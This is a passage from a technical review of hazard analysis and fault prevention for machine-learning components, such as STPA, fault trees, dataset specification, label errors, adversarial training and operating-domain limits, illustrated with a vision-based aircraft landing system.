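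In the first step, the team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths and damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) repeats the handbook's three tests for a hazard. It must be a state of the system, lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and be something engineers want to prevent altogether. "The detector draws a wrong box" fails the first test because it is a cause inside one component. Fog also fails it because it is a state of the surroundings. "The aircraft is close to the ground and out of line with the selected runway" passes all three. The team turns this hazard into the first safety constraint, which is that the aircraft must not come close to the ground unless it is in line with the selected runway.

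The second step is to diagram the control structure, showing the control actions that controllers send to the process they steer and the feedback they receive. In the landing system, the crew selects a runway and switches the autopilot on or off. The autopilot steers the aircraft and, with each new position from the vision system, either continues the approach or breaks it off and climbs away. The learned detector therefore only provides feedback, so its errors can cause harm only through the actions of the autopilot or the crew.

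In the third step, the team takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "continue the approach", the results might look like this:

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The autopilot breaks off a sound approach when the aircraft has too little fuel for another |
| Provided | The autopilot continues the approach when the position estimate is wrong |
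| Too early, too late or out of order | The autopilot continues the approach before the crew has confirmed the selected runway |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The autopilot continues for several seconds after the position estimate has become invalid |

The context matters in every row, because continuing the approach is exactly what the autopilot should do most of the time.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe action might not have its intended effect. In one scenario for the second row, the gap in the training images leads the detector to draw its box around the parallel runway. In another, the position arrives too late.

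In a third scenario, every component works as intended. Suppose that two parallel runways lie 250 metres apart. An aircraft in line with one of them, 6,000 metres out, is only about 2.4 degrees off the line of the other. It stays inside both approach cones until roughly 4,800 metres from the threshold. The detector boxes every runway whose cone contains the aircraft, so it correctly draws two boxes. The cropping code takes the one with the higher confidence. The autopilot treats every position it receives as relative to the runway the crew selected. The aircraft may then turn towards the wrong runway, because nobody arranged for the crew's selection to reach the vision system.

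The autopilot must therefore not continue the approach unless the position refers to the selected runway. Engineers could meet this constraint before use by passing the selection to the vision system, or at run time by adding a check that compares the position with a second source and makes the aircraft climb away if the two disagree. Either way, the team has to repeat the analysis on the changed design, since a new check is another controller that could take unsafe actions of its own.

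All this takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### The same hazard as a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event at the top and branches downward through its causes. Under an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The analysts stop at basic events, which they do not break down further. Written out as a list, a tree for the landing system might read:

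- The aircraft continues the approach on a wrong position. This needs both of the following (AND):
  - The position is wrong for several seconds, for any of these reasons (OR):
    - A: the detector boxes the wrong runway
    - B: a defect in the cropping code shifts every box
    - C: the camera has come out of alignment
  - Nothing stops the approach, which needs both of the following (AND):
    - The check against satellite navigation raises no alarm, for either reason (OR):
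      - D: the check is not running
      - E: the position error is smaller than the check's tolerance
    - F: the crew does not notice in time

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has six minimal cut sets: {A, D, F}, {A, E, F}, {B, D, F}, {B, E, F}, {C, D, F} and {C, E, F}. Even without probabilities, the list shows that it takes at least three basic events to cause the hazard. But F appears in all six sets, so the whole design relies on the crew noticing.

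With numbers, the analysts can go further. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. If they are also rare, the sum over the minimal cut sets is close to the probability of the top event. For the landing system, several of the inputs are missing or will not stay the same:

| Basic event | Possible source of a probability | What could change it |
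|---|---|---|
| A: wrong runway boxed | Error rate on test images | Airport, light, weather |
| B: defect in cropping code | None, since the defect is either there or not | A software update |
| C: camera out of alignment | Maintenance records | Little, for one type of aircraft |
| D: check not running | Hardware reliability data | Little |
| E: error within tolerance | Measured sizes of position errors | Distance between the runways |
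| F: crew does not notice | Trials in a flight simulator | Visibility, workload |

The learned component is responsible for A and strongly influences E. Different events can also arise from the same conditions. For example, low sun can both confuse the detector and dazzle the crew. Multiplying the events' probabilities then underestimates the chance that they occur together.

Burton explains why event A is so hard to quantify. Ideally, a developer would weight every possible input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain, and then require that the system meet its guarantees on a large enough share of that weighted total. For a complex environment, nobody knows the weights. Developers use a measured failure rate instead:

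λ = (test inputs on which the system violates its guarantees) / (all test inputs)

Only inputs that meet the assumed operating conditions count, and 1 − λ must exceed the acceptance criterion. This treats every test input as equally likely in service.

The error rate in service can be much higher than in the tests. In an invented example, a detector boxes the wrong runway on 1 in 1,000 test approaches. All these errors happen at airports with parallel runways, which make up 5 per cent of the test set, so the error rate at those airports is 1 in 50. An airline that flies half its approaches there will see the error on 1 approach in 100, ten times as often as in the tests, even though the network is the same and has no new fault. A fault tree that gives event A a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be wrong for that airline, and it would not show that the probability depends on the mix of airports.

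A backward search can still be worth doing when the numbers are poor. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, engineers at Qualcomm examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They had given the hazard that it might switch itself on where the road was unsuitable the lowest rating under ISO 26262, which brings no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. They then drew a cause tree for the hazard and traced it to a latent learning problem in the perception software that judges the road. An engineer who had read only the rating would have had no reason to look at how that software was trained. They responded by requiring different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its permitted area. The example is only an illustration, because they assumed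 that the remaining risk was too high and did not estimate it.

### Burton's causal model and the bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, with lines connecting it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers draw barriers across the lines on both sides. Burton based his analysis loosely on this diagram and used it to lay out a causal chain for learned components, which he took from the fault, error and failure scheme of Avižienis and colleagues.

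The chain begins with causes such as limited training data or an unsuitable network design, which produce an insufficiency in the trained model. As in the ISO/PAS 8800 chain, a triggering condition (for the runway detector, an airport unlike those in the simulator) then leads to a wrong output. A post-processing step may then reject the output, correct it or compare it with another source. A safety-related failure happens only if this step does not compensate enough and the whole system takes an unsafe action.

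Preventive measures aim to stop the causes from producing the insufficiency, while run-time measures aim to stop the error from leading to the failure. Burton filled in part of such an analysis for a pedestrian detector, and the table gives four of his rows in simplified form.

| Error | Underlying problem | Measure before use | Measure at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Balanced training set | None |
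| Missed pedestrian | Sensitivity to small changes in the image | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of robustness |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False detection | Conditions in use differ from those in training | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The gaps are the most informative part because they show where either design and training or run-time control must provide all the risk reduction. Burton also lists factors that can weaken a measure, such as a shortage of images of a rare class, which limits how balanced a training set can be.

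He proposes two targets for each class of error, one for the model's error rate and one for diagnostic coverage, the share of the remaining errors that run-time measures catch. Suppose the landing system may pass on a wrong-runway position in at most 1 of 100,000 approaches. If the detector makes this error on 1 approach in 1,000, the run-time check has to catch 99 per cent of the errors. If better training halves the error rate, 98 per cent is enough. A developer can therefore meet this limit by improving either side of the bow-tie, as long as both figures are accurate.

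Burton argues that post-processing can catch false detections more easily than missed pedestrians, so developers might accept some extra false detections to miss fewer people. This seems right for pedestrians, because an empty street is normal and a missed person leaves no trace in the output. The argument does not apply to runway detection, because an aircraft on its approach must have a runway ahead of it, so a missing bounding box is easy to notice. In both cases, long unbroken runs of errors are harder to filter than scattered ones.

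Burton's model is a framework for arguments, and he does not test it on a real detector. His table on pedestrian detection has no measured values. He admits that the last step, from evidence about a machine-learning model to a claim about its failure rate in service, involves a "leap of faith" that good evidence can reduce but not eliminate.

### Hazards without failures, and probabilities

The fault tree above omits the scenario with two approach cones. An analyst could add it, since basic events need not be failures, but would have to think of it first. Analysts drawing a fault tree usually ask how each part could break. In STPA, the team has to ask what the autopilot assumes about the position it receives, which leads more directly to the missing link between the crew's selection and the vision system.

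STPA gives no probabilities. The team assumes the worst case at each step, so it knows that an unsafe control action could lead to a loss but not whether this would happen once in a thousand approaches or once in ten million. This is a serious gap when there are 320 loss scenarios, because the team can use only its judgement to decide which to deal with first. A team can sensibly use STPA to find scenarios and then build fault trees for those whose events someone can measure.

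It is less certain than STPA's reputation suggests that it finds more than the older methods. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite the claim that it uncovers more causal scenarios with less time and effort, but that claim comes from Leveson and Thomas, who have an interest in the method because they developed and teach it.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard analysis of MammoBot, a prototype two-armed robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for breast X-rays. Staff cannot hold the patients themselves because of the radiation. The robot's developers at the University of York did the analysis with radiographers, roboticists and legal experts.

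They analysed technical and procedural deviations with SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems in which analysts apply five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to each step. They used STPA only for the actions of radiographers and patients, and identified 35 unsafe control actions over eight stages of the procedure, 19 of which they rated as high hazards. They also identified seven common user errors that could occur at any stage. For example, a radiographer might accept the robot's estimate of the patient's posture before it has settled, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

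The team had written 19 requirements before the analysis. It tightened all of them and added eight more, recording which method had prompted each change:

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements tightened | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |

One of the new requirements, traced to both methods, keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. A similar rule for the landing system could prevent the autopilot from continuing the approach until the position has been steady for some time and agrees with the selected runway.

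Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed hazards. Their figures fit this conclusion but lend it little support, because the team applied the two methods to different parts of the problem, so each was almost bound to find hazards the other missed. Seven changes came from STPA alone, but a SHARD analysis that covered human actions might have prompted some of them too. A fair comparison would need separate teams to apply each method to the whole procedure. No clinic uses the robot yet, so the hazards come from a model of the procedure and from expert judgement.

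### Experiments instead of a control diagram

In some systems, the learned component is the controller. Developers can train a drone's control policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions in a simulator and the training algorithm favours those that lead to higher numerical rewards. A single network then turns sensor readings directly into movements. Analysts have no separate planner or obstacle-avoidance module to draw in a control structure, and they cannot read the reason for an action from the network's weights.

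Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA for such policies. Losses and hazards are unchanged, but analysts replace the diagram of controllers with phases of the mission, such as take-off, obstacle avoidance and landing. They test the finished policy on each phase separately and look for loss scenarios by adding wind, sensor noise or delays until something goes wrong. They use the results to limit the policy's use or change its training, then repeat the analysis.

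They tried this on a simulated drone that had to carry a package through a forest, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of its target. The drone's policy trained for 20 million time steps. They listed four unsafe actions for obstacle avoidance: not avoiding an obstacle, avoiding one that is not there, reacting too late and reacting too weakly. They then flew the drone past a single tree 20 times at each of several wind speeds.

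| Wind (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with three trees in a cluster and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those in training.

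This conclusion is too generous. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 19 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75 per cent. More seriously, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree even in still air. Those runs counted as successes because it did not crash, but keeping that distance was one of the safety constraints from the first step of the analysis. By that constraint, the drone was not safe in any of the conditions tested.

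The near misses are the more useful result, because a developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen 100 per cent in still air and had no reason to retrain. In response, Senczyszyn and colleagues added a penalty for flying too close and trained the drone for three million more steps at each wind level. They have not published results for the retrained drone, so it is unknown whether these changes made it safer.

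The experiments supply some of the numbers that ordinary STPA lacks. But each number applies to one simulated condition, and turning them into a probability of failure in service would require knowing how often each wind speed and tree arrangement occurs. These frequencies are the missing weighting that Burton describes.

### Language models as analysts

STPA is laborious, which is one reason few developers outside aviation, cars and similar industries use it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose that a language model do much of the listing while people review the results at critical points. They tried this on an assistant that recommends hiking trails, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They began with 20 groups of people and organisations that the assistant might affect, far more than an STPA team would normally consider, and identified 145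 losses. The model generated 1,159 hazards from these losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

Some of the results were useful. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Others would fail the handbook's tests. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. They chose three hazards to develop further: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. The choice is understandable because they wanted to show that the method works for more than physical safety, but it left out the only hazard among their published examples that could injure a hiker. When a list of a thousand hazards takes little effort to produce,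 the work becomes selecting from it, which needs expertise that these developers are short of.

Hong and colleagues did not measure the quality of the output, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues did so for a different system, the aircraft wheel brakes that the STPA handbook uses as an example. They gave GPT-4o the control diagram, the losses, the hazards and a few sample answers, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then rated each item.

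| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is encouraging. One of the items was that the brake controller applies the brakes during the take-off run, which is a real danger and clearly stated. The result in the second row is much weaker than it looks, because the list of hazards in the prompt included some from unrelated systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 referred to these hazards, including a satellite communication error that stops the collection of scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios would count as useful for the aircraft, or 54 per cent instead of 98. The fault is largely in the set-up, since the prompt supplied the unrelated hazards, but the rating scheme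 was also too lenient in accepting them in an analysis of wheel brakes.

The handbook is also public, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen it in training. They cite evaluations by other groups in which half or fewer of the outputs were correct. Those groups used older models and gave them less context, so the improvement may be real. Current models are more capable than GPT-4o, but checking whether the improvement is real would require a new test on an unpublished system.

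Even a perfect score on this kind of test would not show whether the list left out any hazards, which is the more important question, because the raters judged only the items on it. For the landing system, a language model could produce 50 plausible unsafe control actions and still omit the two approach cones. A tired reviewer who has just approved 50 good items may be less likely to look for a missing one.

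Tools built around language models can also fail in ways that have little to do with the quality of the answers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The unsafe actions it lists include failing to log a call to the model, e-mailing a report while validation errors remain unresolved, and attributing two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. Each of these leads to a constraint on the tool, such as holding back a report until someone has dealt with the errors.

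## Preventing faults through data, training and limits on use

Once an analysis has traced a hazard to a gap in the training images, developers can add the missing images or keep the system from operating in the conditions the gap affects. Most projects start with the data, then turn to the training procedure, and narrow the operational design domain (ODD) when neither is enough. Published tests of these measures usually report an average score over a test set, which can rise even when the errors that lead to hazards stay just as frequent.

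### From operating conditions to a data specification

Dangerous cases are rare, so a training set tends to contain few of them unless the developers specify otherwise. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated that about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 do not work without a specification. A data specification partly makes up for a missing specification by defining which images the training set must contain, although it cannot define the correct bounding box for every possible image.

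Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived an operational design domain (ODD) for a runway detector in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* It limits six quantities: the distance to the runway, the lateral and vertical angles of the approach, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. The network receives only pixels, so they had to translate these limits into properties of images.

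Part of the translation is geometry. For a runway straight ahead, the width in the image is

w = f × W / d

where W is the real width, d is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The images that Bougacha and colleagues generated are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, which makes f about 887. A runway 45 metres wide is then about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres and 143 pixels wide at 280 metres. The specification has to ask for both sizes and for everything in between.

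Cappi and colleagues also sorted the contents of an image by how much they should matter to the detector. The runway's four-sided shape, clear edges and main markings are essential. The control tower or tyre marks may help, but the detector has to work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. If an explanation method shows that a trained network relies on the vegetation, the developers have to change the data or retrain. The National Academies note that developers can design the training set to break such a false association if they anticipate it. Practical methods for handling unanticipated associations are still a research problem.

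The last part of the translation is a set of data quality requirements that someone can check:

| Requirement | Meaning | What the check on the runway images found |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source provides images fit for the task | The comparison of synthetic with real images remained future work |
| Completeness | The set covers the ODD | Aircraft positions filled the whole approach cone, at airports around the world |
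| Representativeness | Each parameter has the specified range and distribution | Training and test images were similar, with few large boxes |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | Software projected the runway corners into each synthetic image |

The shortage of large boxes deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because a runway looks large only in the last seconds before landing. To check that the training set was representative, Cappi and colleagues compared it with the test set, which they assumed represented the ODD faithfully. But most images in both sets came from the same generator, so the two sets could match closely and still lack the same kinds of image.

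### What the dataset safety analysis asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for datasets, with stages for requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) explain that the standard's dataset safety analysis takes place during the first three stages. The team looks for insufficiencies in the data that could make the vehicle unsafe, and responds to each with a new requirement or another countermeasure. The standard's data properties guide the search: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The analysis uses the familiar methods of HAZOP, fault trees, FMEA and STPA.

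For the runway detector, such an analysis might produce these entries:

| Stage | Insufficiency | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The specification sets no number of images with parallel runways | Require images for several distances between the runways |
| Design | One flight simulator is to supply every image | Add a second simulator and satellite images |
| Implementation | Cleaning has removed most approaches over hills | Generate replacements, or exclude the airports concerned |

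The problem in the last row is plausible. Bougacha and colleagues planned about 30,000 images from each of their five sources and kept between 18,000 and 26,000. The discarded images included some with missing runway markings and some whose camera position lay inside a hill in the terrain model. If such discards cluster at mountain airports, a sensible cleaning step has created a gap in the data.

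Independence means that information must not leak between the training data and the evaluation data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that images of one runway are so alike that a random split would put near-copies in both sets. Bougacha and colleagues avoided this by assigning each airport to either training or testing.

Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements show how hard it is to connect a dataset to a hazard. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. This can detect a broken labelling process, but 10,000 annotated images of one street would pass. Reviewers have to confirm that the number is adequate for the ODD, yet the worked case includes no calculation to support it. Another requirement allows annotated pedestrians to be at most 70 per cent hidden. A dataset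 can meet it without including anyone stepping out from between parked cars with only a head and shoulder showing.

One remedy is to link every condition in the ODD to the images that cover it, and every image back to a condition. Rabe proposes a formal method for this in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*. ISO/PAS 8800 now sets requirements for machine learning in cars, so Rabe's complaint that safety standards set none is out of date there. But the National Academies still say research is needed on better tools for specifying data requirements and collecting data that meet them.

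### Missing and wrong labels

A network can still learn the wrong thing from a complete set of images if the labels are wrong. If nobody has drawn a box around a pedestrian, training rewards the network for treating that person as background.

Such omissions are common even in well-known datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate two datasets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of varied everyday scenes, COCO and Pascal VOC. At least 11 annotators judged the class of each object. Experts then estimated how many visible objects had no label before and after the re-annotation. The last column below counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to the annotators.

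| Dataset | Visible objects without a label, original | After re-annotation | Large, clear objects missing, relative to the number of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The KITTI figure overstates mistakes because it includes regions that the original labellers had marked to be ignored. The last column measures mistakes more fairly, but it excludes small objects, and a pedestrian who is small in the image may be at the distance where a fast car has to start braking.

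Missing boxes were the most common label error in every dataset, and they also seem to do the most damage. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) tested this by introducing three kinds of error into the labels. The milder of two levels removed 20 per cent of the boxes, added one false box per image, or distorted boxes in 20 per cent of the images. Missing boxes harmed the detector most on every dataset and with every amount of training data. The amounts of each error are not strictly comparable, so the ranking is more certain for these mixtures than for label errors in general.

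Bougacha and colleagues trained two detectors on the runway data, one with labels for the runways just outside the approach cone and another without them, so comparing the two can show which errors follow from this labelling choice.

| | Near-boundary runways unlabelled | Near-boundary runways labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Near-boundary runways found | 57% | 95% |
| Average precision over all runways | 0.91 | 0.97 |

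Leaving one group unlabelled reduced detection in that group by 38 percentage points, but the overall score fell by only 0.06. The omission was deliberate and may be desirable, because a runway just outside the cone can be the parallel one, on which the aircraft must not land. If the unlabelled group were pedestrians in dark clothing, the same small drop in the overall score would hide a serious danger.

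Label errors also distort evaluation. Penquitt and colleagues scored existing detectors against the original and corrected labels. On KITTI, correcting the labels lowered the score of a detector fitted to the original labels from 78.5 to 27.3 points, while Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The fitted detector had apparently learned to ignore objects that the labellers left unlabelled. The top-scoring detector on KITTI changed, although Penquitt and colleagues say that corrected labels leave the ranking of detectors largely stable.

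Checking every label by hand is expensive, so developers look for ways to find the suspicious ones. In the comparison by Penquitt and colleagues, the simplest method worked best. It runs a detector over the images and lists the most confident boxes that match no label. On KITTI, it found 62 per cent of the label errors, and 57 per cent of its proposals were real errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44 and 28 per cent. Three more elaborate methods did worse, though they had done well in earlier tests on artificial errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports gains on both real and simulated errors with a method that this comparison did not include.

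An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), found that at least 18 per cent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate and that up to 66 per cent of the errors went undetected. Careless re-annotation could also introduce more errors than it fixed.

Software that labels runways automatically computes the labels from the coordinates of the corners, so one wrong coordinate shifts the label in every image of that runway. A 3-metre sideways error moves a corner by less than half a pixel at 6,000 metres but by more than nine pixels at 280 metres. To correct the coordinates, Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera directly above each runway threshold and discarded unusable views. They then used a small detector, trained on 500 hand-labelled images, to find the threshold markings, and converted the markings' corners back into coordinates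 using geometry. Labelling 500 images by hand is a far better use of human effort than labelling 110,000, as long as the small detector has no consistent bias of its own.

### Filling gaps with more sources and altered images

The obvious way to supply missing conditions is to collect more images. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of five image sources, and the one trained on all five had the best average score. Detectors trained on four sources came closer to that score than those trained on only one. Relying on one source is therefore much riskier than leaving out one of five, at least when the other four resemble the missing one. Detectors trained on one of two flat satellite maps did reasonably well on the other but worse on images with three-dimensional scenery.

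Data augmentation adds variety by altering images that developers already have, which costs less than collecting new ones. Developers may rotate or rescale an image, change its brightness or add noise, adjusting the label to match. The network then trains on many versions of the same runway and is less likely to rely on one lighting level or position. Pavlitska and colleagues list augmentation as a treatment for poor generalisation but give no measurement of its effect.

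Augmentation can only supply variations that somebody has thought of and can imitate. Darkening a daytime image doesn't reproduce a night approach, because it doesn't turn on the runway lights. Some alterations are also wrong for the task. Mirroring an image reverses the runway number, so a network that later has to read the number would learn from incorrect examples.

Recent tests often combine augmentation with other changes, which makes the effect of augmentation hard to isolate. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained detectors for laser-scanner data on equal numbers of clean and artificially degraded scans. It tested them on both kinds, which is good practice because it exposes any drop in performance on clean scans. But the complete method also changed the order of training and the network design, and the comparison with other methods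 does not separate these effects. A developer who adopted only the degraded scans therefore could not know how much of the overall gain to expect.

### Adversarial training

A network can change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training targets this sensitivity by searching for the most damaging small alteration and training on it. The objective is

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

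Here x is an image, y is its correct label and D is the distribution that the training data represent. The network f has weights θ, and the loss L is large when its output is far from the label. δ is a change to the image, and ε limits its size, for example to a few steps of brightness per pixel. The inner part of the formula is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. The outer part minimizes this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, by adjusting the weights.

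For each batch of images, the algorithm alters the images in several small steps that increase the loss, pulling the perturbation back within its limit after each step. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The search for the worst perturbation is approximate, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

The formula takes the worst case over δ, not over conditions, so the method does not make up for an airport that is missing from D. Fog and snow change an image by much more than ε and in more complicated ways. The National Academies similarly note that, in verification, simple image perturbations often cannot describe real changes such as different weather.

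Making a network more robust usually reduces its accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) measures this loss for two networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ, that recognise a place from a photograph. The score is the percentage of photographs for which the network's first match is the right place. The paper compares ordinary adversarial training with its own variant, ARAFT.

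| | SuperVLAD | BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean points lost after three rounds of training, ordinary method | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Clean points lost after three rounds, ARAFT | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Best score under attack for at most 5 clean points, ordinary method | 0 | 0 |
| Best score under attack for at most 5 clean points, ARAFT | 47.3 | 55.3 |
| Best score under attack for at most 10 clean points, ordinary method | 21.7 | 28.7 |
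| Best score under attack at any cost, ordinary method | 56.1 | 58.3 |

The zeros mean that no version from the ordinary method was within the limit, so the developer would have to keep the original network, which has no robustness. The ordinary method overtook ARAFT only when it gave up at least 13 points of clean accuracy. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the same validation images were used to choose the best versions.

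*FrameShield* (2025), a study of detecting unusual events in video, describes the loss of clean accuracy as intrinsic to robust training. It also tried TRADES, an objective that explicitly balances accuracy and robustness, and got slightly better clean accuracy but noticeably less robustness. Some loss may well be unavoidable, but the table suggests its size depends heavily on the method.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On SuperVLAD, ARAFT gained 47.3 points under attack and lost 4.6 on clean images. If every error were equally bad, attacked images would have to make up about 9 per cent of all images for the gain to outweigh the loss. A landing aid will rarely be attacked, while the loss on clean images applies on every approach. The threshold would be lower if errors under attack were much more dangerous than ordinary ones.

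Protection from adversarial training does not reliably carry over to other attacks or classes of object either. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) notes that a network can overfit to the attack used in training and become less resistant to others. *AdROD* (2026) proposes a different defence for detectors in cars and tests it on attacks that hide stop signs, against one detector adversarially trained on stop signs and another trained on people. The new defence roughly matched the detector trained on stop signs and clearly beat the one trained on people. Training against attacks on one class of object evidently gave much less protection to another.

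### Fewer hazardous errors or a better average

None of these training results measures hazards. *AdROD* cites an earlier evaluation in which a car broke a traffic rule only when the detector missed a stop sign in several consecutive frames. Training that halves the number of missed frames may therefore prevent many violations or none, depending on whether the remaining misses are consecutive.

Measuring hazardous errors requires running the detector within the full system and observing how the vehicle behaves. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, did this for an experimental Boeing system in the X-Plane simulator. The system used a neural network to track the runway centreline from camera images while the aircraft taxied. The researchers searched automatically for conditions in which the aircraft strayed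 far from the centreline or left the runway. They grouped the failures, confirmed the causes with specially designed tests and retrained the network using these findings. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure, and the aircraft followed the centreline better overall.

Although older, this work is better evidence for a safety claim than most newer scores. It measured the aircraft's path, so persistent errors counted fully and brief ones that the controller smoothed out counted for little. Retraining also targeted known causes of dangerous behaviour. However, the improvement was shown only in simulation, using X-Plane, the source whose images transferred worst in the later runway comparison. Retraining also did not remove every kind of failure.

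The National Academies propose that benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks divide each task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then train a component to keep risk (harm multiplied by probability) below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. This would expose a landing aid that does poorly on parallel runways but well on average because its test set has few of them. The National Academies add that few public datasets exist for safety-critical applications.

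### Narrowing the operational design domain

A limit on use leaves the weakness in the network and removes the conditions that would activate it. Cappi and colleagues added such limits as problems appeared. An object detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they admitted only positions inside the approach cone of a single runway. They excluded night and bad weather because their image generator could not render them realistically. The effects differ from limit to limit:

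| Limit | Hazard it is meant to remove | Service it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the approach cone of one runway only | Lining up with the wrong runway | Some or all of the approach at airports with parallel runways |
| Runway fully visible | Wrong position from a hidden corner | Approaches in which something blocks the camera's view |
| Clear daylight | Missed runway in darkness or fog | Night and bad-weather landings |
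| Striped threshold markings | Confusion with a road or taxiway | Runways without these markings |

The clear-daylight limit shows how much a restriction on use can reduce a system's usefulness. Cappi and colleagues want vision-based landing to relieve a pilot under heavy workload, possibly one flying alone. But in clear daylight the pilot can usually see the runway, and the system would be unavailable in bad weather, when help would be most welcome. The team considered the limit obsolete after connecting a flight simulator that could show bad weather, but the later ODD kept it.

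ISO 34503, a standard for driving systems that Cappi and colleagues draw on, distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, the real conditions that a system may meet. Designers should bring the ODD as close to the target domain as they safely can, because somebody else has to provide the service in any conditions left outside it. For example, a hypothetical detector might box the wrong runway on 1 in 50 approaches at airports with parallel runways and never do so elsewhere. Barring those airports would eliminate the error, but an airline that flies half its approaches there would lose half the service. Better training data that halved the error rate would keep all of the service but leave the error on 1 in 100 approaches at those airports.

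The system could still be used for part of the approach. The cone that Cappi and colleagues use is 4 degrees wide on each side and starts 5,556 metres out. If the runways are 250 metres apart, an aircraft lined up with one of them leaves the other's cone about 3,600 metres out. The system would be unavailable for roughly the first third of the approach and could then take over.

But the hazard would remain. The ODD only places the aircraft outside the second runway's cone. That runway is still in view, and the detector can still box it, as the near-boundary results show. A limit removes a hazard by design only if it excludes every situation in which the error can occur and something enforces it in operation. Here, the designers would have to exclude airports with parallel runways or tell the system which runway the crew has selected.

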